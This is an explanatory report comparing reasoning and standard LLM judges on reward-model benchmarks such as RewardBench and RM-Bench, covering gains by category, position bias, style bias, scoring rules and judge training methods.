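# Reasoning models as AI judges: results by category on reward-model and judge benchmarks

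## How judges are tested and what is being compared

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that picks the best of several AI-written answers or scores an answer. Developers use such judges to rank models, choose among drafts, and produce feedback for training new models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the practice, gave two reasons for using a model instead of human graders: it can make far more comparisons, and it can write an explanation of each verdict.

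Many newer models can also reason at length, writing a long chain of working before they commit to an answer. A reasoning judge does this before its verdict, while a standard judge gives its verdict at once or after a short explanation. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one model used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) with reasoning as without, depending on the dataset. It is therefore useful for anyone who runs a judge to know which kinds of question benefit enough from reasoning to justify the extra tokens. Benchmarks can help show this because they sort their test items into categories, or splits, such as mathematics, code, safety and chat, and score each one separately.

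### Judges and reward models

A reward model also rates answers, usually to supply the training signal for another model. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper behind the benchmark RewardBench, describe how developers make one. They copy a language model and train the copy on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Often they also replace its last layers, so that it puts out a single number where it used to put out words. The result is a scalar reward model. It reads the prompt with one answer at a time and returns a score *r*. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability that the first answer is the better one:

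P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The probability that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training widens the lead of the preferred answers. Benchmarks don't use the probability and count the answer with the higher score as the chosen one.

A scalar model's scores can be hard to interpret because they come without reasons. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports three scores that one such model gave to explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation, which names quantum superposition, got 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the explanation wrong, but that version still got 4.47. A longer version of the wrong explanation got 4.66, which is higher than the correct one.

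A generative reward model gives its judgment in words. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several that reason before they judge. Given two lists of the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, one of these models wrote its own marking scheme, with 40% of the weight on accuracy, then checked both lists against it and named a winner. Such models differ little from LLM judges, and *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) suggests viewing LLM judges as a form of generative reward model. A more important difference for testing is that a scalar model scores each answer separately, while a judge that compares answers is given both at once.

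### One test item

One mathematics item in JudgeBench requires counting how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 counts twice because it is 7 × 7, so the count is 8. Assistant A gets this right. Assistant B explains more but undercounts the 49. The benchmark therefore labels A's answer as preferred and B's as rejected.

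Zhang and colleagues show how two judges compared the pair. Both judges had instructions to consider accuracy and ignore length. The standard judge chose B and praised its more detailed explanations. The reasoning judge calculated ⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8, found B's error and chose A.

### Accuracy, chance and the gain

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the label. Only the final choice counts, so a judge can be right for poor reasons. On most of these benchmarks the judge chooses between two answers, so the chance level is 50%. Most items in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, have one good answer among four, which lowers the chance level to 25%. An accuracy of 60% is therefore fairly respectable on sets of four, though weak on pairs.

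The gain is the quantity to watch in any comparison of the two kinds of judge:

gain = accuracy of the reasoning judge − accuracy of the standard judge

with both accuracies taken on the same split and the difference given in percentage points. It is a net figure. The items that only the reasoning judge gets right push it up, and the items that only the standard judge gets right pull it down. The second group is real. On a question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork, Zhang and colleagues found the standard judge siding with the correct answer, while the reasoning judge talked itself into the wrong one. A gain near zero can mean that reasoning changed nothing, or that it fixed and broke about equally many verdicts.

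### Why careful studies show each pair twice

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of what they contain. This is position bias, and it can be large. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) put 1,120 pairs to three models in both orders. Reversing the order produced a conflicting verdict on 25% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

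Some newer models still favor one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 comparisons in which Claude-Haiku-4.5 changed its verdict when the order changed. The model picked the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tested on the same data, had almost no overall bias toward either position.

The remedy for position bias is to run every pair in both orders, but researchers score the results differently. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes the common practice of counting conflicting verdicts as a tie. In JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues are stricter and mark the item wrong if the judge picks response A in one order and response B in the other. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues tested every RewardBench pair in both orders, which balances out a preference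 for either position.

The choice of rule affects the gain. Suppose a judge never declares a tie. On a pair where its verdict flips, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so averaging gives it half a point and the strict rule gives it nothing:

strict accuracy = averaged accuracy − ½ × share of pairs that flip

A judge that guesses at random scores 50% under averaging but only 25% under the strict rule, because its verdict flips on half the pairs. Tan and colleagues nevertheless use 50% as the baseline for guessing, which makes some mediocre judges look worse than they are. Reasoning also makes verdicts more consistent. In a test by Jayarao and colleagues, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were swapped rose from 83.4% to 91.3% when a 4-billion-parameter model reasoned. By the formula above, this increase in consistency alone would make the gain from reasoning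 about four points larger under the strict rule than under averaging.

### Three ways to compare

The cleanest comparison uses a hybrid model, which lets the user switch reasoning on or off, and tests it both ways. Zhang and colleagues did this with three openly available Qwen3 models, of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In each comparison, the two judges have the same size, training and sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is). The only difference between the prompts is that the standard judge is asked for a "short explanation" and the reasoning judge for an "explanation". Little besides the reasoning could therefore explain a difference in accuracy.

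Even this design does not fully isolate the effect of reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, used the developer's recommended settings, which differ slightly between the two modes. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, often failed to state its verdict in the required form. On RewardBench's reasoning category, it failed in 13.9% of cases with reasoning on and 7.5% with it off, so its scores there partly measure its ability to follow a format. At 4 billion parameters, the failure rate was under 1% in both modes. Even without these problems, a hybrid model with its reasoning off may be a better or worse judge than a model trained only to answer directly.

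The second design compares two models of the same size, only one of which was trained to reason. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen-2.5-Instruct-32B, an ordinary chat model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it first on worked judgments from stronger models, and then by trial and error, with a reward of +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for any other outcome. Its average on RewardBench rose from 85.8% to 91.4%. This comparison holds size and starting model fixed, but the trained model has practised judging as well as reasoning.

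As a check, Chen and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same data to give only the verdict. That version scored 90.9% on RewardBench, so nearly all of the improvement on that benchmark was possible without any reasoning. The reasoning version still averaged higher across three benchmarks, at 81.2% against 77.4%. Without such a check, a before-and-after comparison can easily credit reasoning for improvements that came from training on the judging task.

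Some studies use both designs. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, switches reasoning on and off in hybrid models and compares other models with their separate reasoning versions.

Leaderboards, which list different models side by side, provide the weakest evidence. All the models face the same items, and often the same prompt, but they can differ in size, maker, age and training data. For example, *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) found that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B judged code better than a non-reasoning judge with 70 billion parameters. Greater size cannot explain Qwen3-8B's advantage, but more or better code in its training data could.

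Leaderboards can also be unfair to particular models. Most JudgeBench items pair a right and a wrong answer that GPT-4o wrote to the same question. The questions were chosen because GPT-4o does not answer them reliably, which puts it at a disadvantage as a judge. Tan and colleagues tested this effect by building a second set from Claude-3.5-Sonnet's answers, and Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs to 44.8% on its own. Some of the gap between GPT-4o and a reasoning model on the main set is therefore due to this disadvantage. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each generative model and reported whichever worked better, so two neighbouring scores may come from different tasks.

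### Verifiable and preference splits

Every accuracy figure depends on who or what decided the label. In a verifiable split, the label follows from a fact that someone can check. For the code split of RM-Bench, for example, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write several programs for each task, ran unit tests on them, and kept one program that passed and one that failed, so the label is correct if the tests are.

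A preference split records which answer people, or a model used in their place, preferred. For example, the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations takes its labels from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote. These comparisons may have no objectively correct answer. Lambert and colleagues note that older preference test sets have accuracy ceilings of 60% to 70% because the annotators disagreed with each other, and more reasoning will not raise a judge's accuracy far past that. Tan and colleagues also object that, on hard questions, people in a hurry tend to choose the answer that looks more plausible or is merely longer. They argue that a judge should check first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then consider style.

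A split's name does not settle whether it tests taste or checkable correctness. In RewardBench, the "Chat" split mostly pairs a strong model's answer with a weaker model's. In RM-Bench, the "Chat" split pairs correct answers with copies that contain a planted factual error. In one item, for example, one answer correctly attributes the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other attributes it to copper oxide.

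Instruction following can be just as concrete. One item in RewardBench 2 asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and a short program can check for the emojis. The "Factuality" labels in the same benchmark are less reliable than the name suggests, because Malik and colleagues assigned them when two language models agreed on whether an answer was accurate. Safety doesn't fit neatly into either kind, because its labels often follow a written policy on what a model should refuse, and people can dispute the policy.

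These distinctions matter for researchers' usual summary of the evidence. According to that summary, reasoning at length makes judges much more accurate on mathematics and code, but it helps little on chat, instruction following and human preference, and sometimes makes them worse there.

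## RewardBench: flat on easy chat, large gains on reasoning and on hard chat

Reasoning makes judges much more accurate on RewardBench's Reasoning split. It barely changes their scores on the Chat split, except for the smallest models. On Chat Hard, the benchmark's other chat split, the gain can be as large as on mathematics and code.

### What the four splits contain

Lambert and colleagues built the benchmark mostly from existing test sets.

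| Split | Pairs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 290 pairs from AlpacaEval and 68 from MT Bench, two sets of open-ended requests |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 319 adversarial and 100 ordinary pairs from LLMBar, 37 close pairs from MT Bench |
| Safety | 740 | 490 requests that a model should refuse, 250 harmless requests with alarming words |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 447 mathematics pairs, 984 code pairs (164 in each of six programming languages) |

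Chen and colleagues swap the last two totals, but the subsets in the original paper add up to the figures above.

The Chat pairs are easy by design. Some compare an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker early model, and others compare an MT Bench answer rated 10 with one rated 1. The MT Bench pairs in Chat Hard are closer in quality, with one answer rated 7 or 8 and the other rated 5 or 6.

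Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, which includes adversarial pairs designed to fool LLM judges. In these pairs, the rejected answer typically looks good but responds to a slightly different prompt. In an invented example, the user asks how to store fresh basil, and the rejected answer gives an excellent explanation of how to store dried basil. These pairs also fool reward models. Lambert and colleagues found that Starling-RM-34B, a scalar reward model, chose correctly on 91.0% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs but only 31.3% of the largest adversarial group.

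In the code pairs, the rejected program contains a bug and often differs from the correct one by only one or two tokens. Each mathematics pair consists of a reference solution and a wrong answer from a model.

The overall score is the plain average of the four splits, so one Chat pair affects it four times as much as one Reasoning pair. Within Reasoning, the official scoring weights mathematics and code equally, although code has more than twice as many pairs. The original benchmark also had a fifth section of older human-preference test sets. The comparisons of reasoning and standard judges leave it out, so they provide little evidence of how well judges predict ordinary human preferences.

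### Switching reasoning on and off

Jayarao and colleagues tested three small Qwen3 models on all four RewardBench splits, and the models judged every pair of responses in both orders. Each cell shows accuracy without reasoning, accuracy with reasoning, and the gain.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.97 → 83.03 (+19.06) | 44.52 → 46.60 (+2.08) | 47.77 → 48.11 (+0.34) | 51.53 → 70.32 (+18.79) |
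| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.45 → 93.02 (+6.57) | 46.60 → 60.14 (+13.54) | 71.59 → 71.69 (+0.10) | 65.79 → 86.92 (+21.13) |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.11 → 96.09 (+0.98) | 60.09 → 78.78 (+18.69) | 84.19 → 87.70 (+3.51) | 77.06 → 96.08 (+19.02) |

On Chat, the 4B model gave seven more correct verdicts out of 716 with reasoning. Its gain on Chat Hard was only a third of a point smaller than its gain on Reasoning. Reasoning gained more than Chat Hard at all three model sizes in Jayarao and colleagues' table, although they write that Chat Hard consistently shows the largest gap. The 4B model's errors fell by 83% on Reasoning, much more than the 47% on Chat Hard.

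The smallest model, at 0.6B, is an exception to the flat results on easy chat, with a gain of 19 points. Malformed verdicts can't explain this gain, because their rate on Chat hardly moved (6.70% without reasoning and 6.56% with it). Averaged over the four splits, the gain is almost the same at every size (10.1, 10.3 and 10.6 points), but the 0.6B model gains on easy chat and hardly at all on hard chat, while the 4B model does the opposite.

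Reasoning may help most with pairs that a model cannot judge immediately but can work out. Chat Hard seems too hard for the 0.6B model with or without reasoning. With reasoning on, 7% of its Chat Hard verdicts were unreadable, and guessing on the rest would give about the 46.6% that it scored.

An overlap count for the 4B model shows how many verdicts reasoning fixed and how many it broke:

| Split | Only the reasoning judge right | Only the standard judge right |
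|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.66% | 1.82% |
| Chat Hard | 22.53% | 3.96% |
| Safety | 6.15% | 2.70% |
| Reasoning | 16.58% | 1.72% |

On Reasoning, the judge corrected almost ten wrong verdicts for every correct one it made wrong. The ratio was nearly six to one on Chat Hard and about three to two on Chat. Consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places, rose from 76.44% to 96.40% on Reasoning and from 72.81% to 80.04% on Chat Hard. On Chat, it was 95.25% in both modes.

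These counts imply that the standard judge was right on about 81.6% of Reasoning verdicts, above the 77.06% in the main results. The gap could arise because the main results give mathematics and code equal weight, as the official scoring does, while the overlap counts every verdict once. If so, the gain is roughly 30 points on mathematics and 8 on code. These back-calculated estimates suggest that "mathematics and code" may be too broad a category.

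### Rubrics, examples and votes as alternatives

Reasoning is one of several ways to use extra computation on a verdict. Jayarao and colleagues also gave the standard judge a rubric (a written marking scheme), a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or seven worked examples. In a fourth variant, they combined several of the judge's verdicts into a final choice. For the 4B model, the table shows each method's change in points from the plain standard judge and its average computation as a multiple of that judge's.

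| Change | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | +0.98 | +18.69 | +3.51 | +19.02 | 1.8× |
| Rubric | −1.95 | +8.77 | +11.15 | +1.46 | 1.3× |
| Reference answer | 0.00 | +10.25 | +5.81 | +8.59 | 1.4× |
| Seven examples | −0.84 | +9.32 | +7.50 | +2.09 | 8.2× |
| Repeated verdicts | +0.98 | +1.64 | +0.27 | +0.71 | 3.0× |

Repeating the verdict uses more compute than reasoning. The two tie on Chat, but repeating the verdict helps little in the other categories. Extra compute alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gains on Chat Hard and Reasoning. The other aids give about half of reasoning's gain on Chat Hard, but only the reference answer helps much on Reasoning.

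The compute estimates count arithmetic operations. Most of the standard judge's operations go into reading the prompt and the two answers, and reasoning does not change that number. The operations spent on writing rose by a factor of 3.6 to 7.3 at 4B, depending on the split. Anyone who pays by the written token or waits for the verdict will notice that increase more than the overall factor of 1.8. The estimates also assign the same number of reading operations to all three model sizes, which cannot be right, so the ratios are approximate.

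Safety is the split where reasoning judges scored lower than standard judges given a rubric. The 4B standard judge with a rubric scored 95.34%, against 87.70% for the reasoning judge without one. The gap was larger for the 1.7B model, at 84.46% against 71.69%. The 0.6B model did not follow this pattern, because the rubric lowered its score from 47.77% to 43.99%.

Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the nature of safety judgments, which apply a policy, but their rubrics suggest a more specific explanation. They wrote a separate rubric for each group of pairs, and the Safety rubrics define the correct answer as one that refuses dangerous requests and helps with harmless requests that contain alarming words. A judge given this definition has little left to do except identify which answer is the refusal. The result therefore shows that the standard judge lacked the policy, and a long chain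 of reasoning is a poor way to recover an unstated policy. It is weak evidence that rubrics in general beat reasoning on safety.

*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with an experiment in which Qwen3-8B wrote its own rubric for each prompt before it saw the answers. On Safety, these rubrics cut the reasoning judge's accuracy from 87.55% to 68.07% and the standard judge's from 86.41% to 70.89%, whereas a rubric that contains the benchmark's policy helps a great deal.

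### A larger model and newer ones

In the same experiment, Yue and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off. They set aside 100 pairs from each split, tested on the rest and averaged three runs. With reasoning on, the model's score fell from 94.44% to 93.80% on Chat, but rose from 64.61% to 81.18% on Chat Hard, from 86.41% to 87.55% on Safety, and from 84.09% to 97.94% on Reasoning. For this model, the gain was larger on Chat Hard (16.6 points) than on Reasoning (13.9 points).

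Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used labelled examples from the held-out pairs to write a short judging guide for each split. Each guide gave the judge a procedure to follow and usually some principles. With these guides, the standard Qwen3-8B scored 72.66% on Chat Hard and 92.43% on Reasoning. These scores recover about half of the gain from reasoning on Chat Hard and 60% of it on Reasoning. The procedures include a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, so the guides probably work in part by getting a standard judge to do some reasoning.

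Newer models have less to gain from reasoning. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in April 2026, scored 93.02% on Chat, 83.15% on Chat Hard, 91.98% on Safety and 98.67% on Reasoning. It beat the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B on every split except Chat. Reasoning could add at most 1.3 points to its score on the Reasoning split, so the gains of 14 to 21 points there apply to smaller and older judges. On Chat Hard, its score could still rise by about 17 points.

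### Training a judge to reason

Chen and colleagues trained their RM-R1 models specifically as judges, unlike these Qwen3 models. The training used judgments with reasoning written out by stronger models, followed by reinforcement learning. They also measured what each step contributed.

In the first step, called distillation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged just under 9,000 pairs and wrote out its reasoning. About a quarter of these judgments were wrong, mostly on harder chat tasks. For those pairs, OpenAI's o3 received the faulty reasoning and the correct verdict, and wrote a corrected version. The model being trained then learned to reproduce the finished judgments word by word.

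The second step, reinforcement learning, uses about 64,000 pairs. The model writes seven judgments of each pair, and each one earns its +1 or −1. The method, called GRPO, then compares each judgment with the other attempts at the same pair:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the seven) / standard deviation of the seven rewards

Suppose five of the seven judgments are correct. The mean reward is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the standard deviation is about 0.90. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of +0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all seven reach the same verdict, the model learns nothing from the pair about which judgment to prefer. A penalty also keeps the model close to its version at the start of this step.

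The model is prompted to first classify the task as "reasoning" or "chat". For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. For a chat task, which includes safety questions, it writes a rubric with weights, justifies them, and uses the rubric to evaluate both answers. Training rewards only the verdict, so the model can learn to write whatever solutions and rubrics lead to correct choices.

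The results for the model with 32 billion parameters show the effect of adding these parts:

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 |
| … with rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| … with rubrics and task classing | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| Full RM-R1, with distillation first | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 |

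From the first row to the last, Chat falls by 0.5 points, or two pairs out of 358, while Chat Hard rises by 8.8 points, Safety by 5.1 and Reasoning by 8.9. Reinforcement learning alone accounts for 7.2 of the 8.8 points on Chat Hard and 8.1 of the 8.9 on Reasoning, although Chen and colleagues describe the improvement from it as slight. Reinforcement learning alone also lowers Chat by 3.3 points, most of which the full version recovers. Classifying the task first adds about two points on Reasoning.

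The pattern looks like the one for Qwen3, but this comparison also adds training on preference data. Two thirds of the about 72,000 training pairs concern mathematics, code and similar problems. Another 8,504 deal with length bias, the habit of favouring longer answers, and could plausibly help with the attractive wrong answers in Chat Hard. The same researchers' verdict-only control nearly matched RM-R1 overall, but they didn't publish its scores by split.

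### The same training without the reasoning

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) gives the breakdown by category for a similar pair of judges. The reasoning judges were trained with the same kind of reward, starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, which already reason. A control, DirectJudge, was trained from the same models on the same data to give its verdict directly. The last two rows of this table compare judges that were both trained to judge but differ in whether they reason.

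| Comparison | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning off and on (Jayarao and colleagues) | +1.0 | +18.7 | +3.5 | +19.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off and on (Yue and colleagues) | −0.6 | +16.6 | +1.1 | +13.9 |
| 32B, before and after RM-R1 training (Chen and colleagues) | −0.5 | +8.8 | +5.1 | +8.9 |
| 7B, same training without and with reasoning (*Reward Reasoning Model*) | +1.7 | +0.7 | −4.8 | +10.5 |
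| 32B, same training without and with reasoning (*Reward Reasoning Model*) | −1.4 | −4.0 | +1.2 | +7.4 |

In this stricter test, the reasoning judge still does better than the direct judge on Reasoning, but not on Chat Hard. At 32 billion parameters, the direct judge scored 85.1% on Chat Hard and the reasoning judge 81.1%, a difference of about 18 pairs. Voting over 16 attempts raised the reasoning judge's score to only 81.4%.

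The training data may explain this. Five eighths of the examples for the 32B judge came from the Skywork preference collection, also the source of Chen and colleagues' length-bias pairs. A judge that has seen thousands of polished but worse answers may learn to recognise such answers without working through each case. No one has tested this directly, but results from scalar reward models are consistent with this explanation. In the results Chen and colleagues compiled, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 91.0% on Chat Hard and 99.1% on Reasoning without generating any text, although RM-R1 scores higher on RM-Bench, which controls for style.

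On Chat Hard, reasoning helps a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge a lot, but it may add nothing for a model trained on suitable preference pairs. On the Reasoning split, it helps both kinds of model, as long as the standard judge still makes enough mistakes.

### What Chat Hard does to the claim about chat

On RewardBench, reasoning does little for judges that already get about 95% of the easy chat pairs right. The gains are larger for weak judges on the same pairs, and for ordinary Qwen3 models of 1.7 billion parameters or more on Chat Hard. Most of Chat Hard tests instruction following, meaning whether an answer does what the prompt asked, so the gains there conflict with the usual summary that reasoning does little for chat or instruction following.

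The claim could be revised in two ways. Perhaps reasoning helps when a judge can check the label. A judge can establish that an answer addresses the wrong question much as it can establish that a sum is wrong, so Chat Hard would belong with mathematics and code. Or perhaps the benefit depends on difficulty, and reasoning helps on any pair that a quick reading gets wrong. The 0.6B model's 19-point gain on easy chat favours this second explanation.

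RewardBench can't settle this because its two chat splits differ in both respects. The most useful pairs would contain two reasonable answers of similar quality, with no trap in either. Chat Hard has 37 such pairs from MT Bench, few enough that a single verdict moves the score on them by 2.7 points, and all of these comparisons report only one score for the whole split.

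## RM-Bench: gains on mathematics and code when style is controlled

The gains on RewardBench could come from checkable labels or from difficulty, and RM-Bench partly separates these explanations. The labels in its Chat split depend on facts that can be looked up, and the split is about as hard as mathematics for many judges. Yet judges with a much stronger background in reasoning did far better on mathematics but no better, or slightly worse, on Chat.

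### Two answers in three styles

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench so that a judge can't score well just by recognising a strong model's style, as it can on many RewardBench pairs. GPT-4o wrote almost all of the answers, both correct and wrong.

| Domain | Prompts | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's answer | The same answer with a planted factual error |
| Math | 529 | A GPT-4o attempt with the right result | Another attempt with a wrong result |
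| Code | 228 | A program that passes its tests | A program that fails them |
| Safety, harmful requests | 284 | A refusal | A harmful answer from an uncensored Llama model |
| Safety, harmless requests | 157 | A helpful answer | A refusal from GPT-4o, under orders to be overcautious |

The errors can be subtle. One Code task asks for a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong program uses Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds 14.5 to 14, and the longer versions of the answer include the false claim that this function rounds halves away from zero. A judge can catch the mistake by working through the example instead of relying on the explanation.

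GPT-4o's original answers are long and use Markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and bullet points. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a plain detailed version, then summarise that version to make a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three correct answers and three wrong ones.

Response length varies between styles much more in Chat than in Code. In Chat, a concise correct answer averages 40 tokens and a formatted wrong one 489, about twelve times as many. In Code, the averages are 503 and 658. A bias toward long answers can therefore cause more errors in Chat.

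### Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy

The benchmark compares each correct version with each wrong version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. Suppose a scalar reward model scores the six answers to one prompt as shown in brackets below (the scores are invented). A tick means the correct answer scores higher.

| | Wrong, concise (2.0) | Wrong, detailed (4.5) | Wrong, formatted (5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
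| **Correct, concise (3.0)** | ✓ Normal | ✗ Hard | ✗ Hard |
| **Correct, detailed (5.0)** | ✓ Easy | ✓ Normal | ✗ Hard |
| **Correct, formatted (6.0)** | ✓ Easy | ✓ Easy | ✓ Normal |

Normal accuracy covers the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy covers the three cells below it, where the correct answer is the more elaborate one. Hard accuracy covers the three cells above it, where a plainer correct answer faces a more elaborate wrong one. This model scores 100% on Easy, 100% on Normal and 0% on Hard. Each group has three cells, so

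average accuracy = (Easy + Normal + Hard) / 3

which is 67% here. The model does notice the error, because every correct answer beats the wrong answer in the same style by half a point to a point. But moving from the concise style to the formatted one adds at least three points, so style outweighs correctness whenever the two conflict. A judge that ignored content altogether, always chose the more elaborate answer and guessed when the styles matched would score about 100%, 50% and 0%.

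The gap between a judge's Easy and Hard scores is a better sign of how much style affects its judgments, in either direction, than the Hard score alone. A judge that favors short answers will also score well on Hard, so a high score there doesn't prove that it ignores style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, one of the models Liu and colleagues tested, scored 69.4% on Hard and only 57.5% on Easy.

As on RewardBench, the overall score is a plain average across domains, so one Chat prompt counts about four times as much as one Math prompt.

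### Scalar models: strong on safety, near chance on code

The 2024 leaderboard is now history, but it shows what the grid can expose. The best model on it, the scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%. Its results by domain and difficulty were:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
| Math | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
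| Safety, harmful requests | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.2 |
| Safety, harmless requests | 96.4 | 93.4 | 89.6 |

In Chat, the model's errors came mainly from style. It found the factual error in four out of five pairs when the styles matched, but in only one out of three when the wrong answer was more elaborate. In Code, it was right only 57% of the time even when the styles matched, so removing its preference for long answers would still have left it close to guessing. No model on the 2024 leaderboard averaged more than 59.4% on Code.

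Safety scores hardly changed with style. One answer refuses and the other complies, and a model can detect that difference without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning judges therefore have little room to improve on scalar models in this category.

Comparisons on Chat between the 2024 models and newer ones are approximate, because their scores were apparently computed on different numbers of prompts. Liu and colleagues mention 183 Chat prompts in their text but 129 in their table of statistics. Later work, including *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, uses 129. The 2024 Chat scores, however, correspond to whole numbers of correct verdicts only if there were 183 prompts. (Skywork's 33.88% on Hard is 186 out of 549, or three comparisons for each of 183 prompts.)

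INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the scalar model that generates no text, scored 99.1% on RewardBench's Reasoning split but did much worse on RM-Bench. In the results that Chen and colleagues compiled, it scored 65.6% on RM-Bench's Math and 56.8% on its Code. Its Easy accuracy was 91.8% and its Hard accuracy 44.8%. Much of its RewardBench score probably came from cues that have little to do with checking the work, such as the difference in style between a reference solution and a model's answer.

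Some evidence suggests that RM-Bench scores are also more useful to developers than RewardBench scores. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models' benchmark scores with how well language models trained with them performed on mathematics, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few models, neither correlation reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

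### Two starting points at the same size

The most informative comparison of reasoning judges on RM-Bench comes from RM-R1. At each of three sizes, Chen and colleagues trained one judge from an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5 model and another from a DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model, which had already learned to reason from the worked answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

Both judges reason before they give a verdict, so the difference in their accuracy shows what a stronger background in reasoning adds, not how much a reasoning judge gains over a standard one. Each cell gives the accuracy of the judge trained from an instruction-tuned model, followed by that of the judge trained from a distilled model.

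| Size | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 66.6 → 64.0 (−2.6) | 67.0 → 83.9 (+16.9) | 54.6 → 56.2 (+1.6) | 92.6 → 85.3 (−7.3) | 59.7 → 68.1 (+8.4) |
| 14B | 75.6 → 71.8 (−3.8) | 75.4 → 90.5 (+15.1) | 60.6 → 69.5 (+8.9) | 93.6 → 94.1 (+0.5) | 68.8 → 74.4 (+5.6) |
| 32B | 75.3 → 74.2 (−1.1) | 80.2 → 91.8 (+11.6) | 66.8 → 74.1 (+7.3) | 93.9 → 95.4 (+1.5) | 70.4 → 76.7 (+6.3) |

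At 7B and 14B, the instruction-tuned judges' scores on Chat and Math are less than half a point apart. Starting from a distilled model raises the Math score by 15 to 17 points and lowers the Chat score by about three. Difficulty alone can't explain this difference, because both domains had almost the same room for improvement. Checkable labels alone can't explain it either, because the Chat labels are also checkable.

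A likelier explanation is that reasoning helps when a judge can work out which response is better from the text alone. A judge can check a calculation by redoing it, but if it doesn't know whether iron oxide or copper oxide makes Mars red, thinking for longer won't help. This would also fit the large gains on RewardBench's Chat Hard split, where the judge mostly has to compare an answer with the prompt.

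Results on mathematics and code also differ here. At 32B, the distilled start removes 59% of the errors on Math but only 22% on Code. At 7B, both judges are barely better than chance on Code. Reasoning through a program may help only once a model is good enough at following what the program does.

At 32B, the distilled start cuts errors by 23% on Easy, 25% on Normal and 21% on Hard. Because these shares are so close, the improvement on Hard may come from the judge being better at spotting mistakes in any style, rather than from resistance to style. At 7B, however, accuracy falls by 3.3 points on Easy and rises by 8.4 on Hard, so the distilled judge seems less drawn to elaborate answers.

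### What else differs between the two judges

The two judges in each pair had different training. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to make its distilled models, while Chen and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned models about 8,700 worked judgments before reinforcement learning. The distilled models had so much practice at solving problems that they may judge mathematics better because they know more of it, regardless of what they write before a verdict.

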